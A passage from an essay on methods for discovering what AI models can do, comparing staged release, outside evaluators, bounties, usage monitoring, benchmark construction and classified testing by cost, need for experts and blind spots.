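Wider access lets specialists choose which tasks to try. Suppose one specialist in 1,000 would think of trying a particular task. With 50 testers, the chance that at least one of them tries it is about 5%. With 3,000 testers, it is about 95%. The same arithmetic applies to random samples of tasks, and so does the same limitation. If no tester comes from the right field, the chance is close to zero however many testers there are. The companies and open-source developers who first had access to Mythos Preview, for example, were well placed to discover what it could do with software but not in a toxicology laboratory.

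In a staged release, a developer opens access to one group at a time and waits for reports before admitting the next. This works only if the developer can restrict the model again, which it can do while the model runs on its own servers but not after it publishes the weights. The developer's safeguards can also block testing, and CryptanalysisBench could not test two models for this reason. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to give outside evaluators access before release, with a legal safe harbour for tests that would otherwise break the terms of service. They say independent evaluators often find things that a company's own testers miss when concentrating on known threats. They have an interest in the matter because they run such evaluations themselves, but the argument is sound.

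Bounties, which pay people for reporting a discovery, can attract specialists the developer would not have thought to invite. But the developer has to define what it will pay for. Reports that the model can get past a particular safeguard are easy to judge, while an open request for anything unexpected can bring in thousands of trivial reports that experts have to sort. A criminal may also earn more by using an ability than by reporting it. Bounties are therefore likely to work best for abilities that are easy to verify and for people who would rather be paid and credited for reporting an ability than use it to do harm.

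Evaluators who monitor how people use a model don't have to invite testers or guess who will discover what. If a chemist uses a model for an unusual synthesis, the request is recorded even if no evaluator would have thought of it. But by then the chemist already has access to the ability. Someone must also recognise the request as important among millions of others, and outsiders can't see rare requests in published usage data because privacy thresholds exclude them. If people run a model on their own computers, the developer usually has no record at all.

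### Cost, experts and timing

| Method | Cost | Need for scarce experts | When it can find an ability | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job analysis and critical incidents | Surveys and interviews, then writing each task | High | Before release | Work that nobody does yet or will discuss |
| Exams written by models | Low to generate | Low for writing, high for checking | Before release | Most work that needs tools, files or people |
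| Automated discovery | About 34 cents per new task in 2025 | Low, until the answers are hard to judge | Before release | Tasks that the scientist model does not propose |
| Open-world evaluation | From under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars per trial | High | Before or after release | Nearly everything outside the chosen task |
| Expert access and bounties | Payments, support and sorting reports | High, but experts can volunteer | Before or during a staged release | Fields with no testers, and discoveries that people keep secret |
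| Monitoring of use | Low per request | Needed to recognise unusual work | After people have the ability | Private use and requests that nobody notices |

The easier methods save work mainly by leaving out the checking, which can take a lot of work in a careful test. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, had 71 experts in eight fields review 1,051 candidate tasks and more than 32,000 grading criteria. The experts proposed 3,842 changes to the criteria, and the final benchmark has 406 tasks. The benchmark used about nine experts per field, which is manageable for accountancy, but some specialities may not have that many experts worldwide.

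It makes sense to have models propose thousands of tasks and experts work on only a few of them. Licensing bodies' ratings could guide the selection. An evaluator could rate each proposed task by how much harm or benefit would follow if a model could do it, and send only the highest-rated tasks to a specialist. This would still miss tasks whose importance only a specialist would recognise, so specialists should spend some of their time on tasks they choose themselves.

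### When there are hardly any experts

Suppose only five people in the world fully understand an old control system that several power stations still use. GDPval requires one professional to write a task, at least three reviewers to check it and three experts to grade each attempt. Five people could do this only by reviewing and grading each other's work, and all of them would have to be available. If two work for the manufacturer under confidentiality agreements and a third is retired and unwilling to take part, the remaining two cannot independently check a task that either of them wrote.

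If specialists help build a realistic simulation of the control system, a computer can check whether a model has shut it down, so the specialists need not read every attempt. This works for a cyberattack but not for advice, where a plausible answer may contain one fatal mistake. A critical-incident interview is less work for a specialist than writing a full exam, and a retired engineer may be happy to describe an old emergency by phone. Other people can then turn the story into a task, though they might leave out the detail that made the emergency difficult.

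Secrecy is harder to work around. People who know how to build a nuclear weapon are not allowed to write a public exam about it, and a detailed exam could help an attacker. Governments can have specialists with security clearance test a model in a classified setting and publish only the conclusion. Outsiders then have to trust the result without seeing the tasks, how many attempts the model got or how well the testers elicited its abilities. If the test found nothing, outsiders can't tell whether that is excellent evidence or almost worthless.
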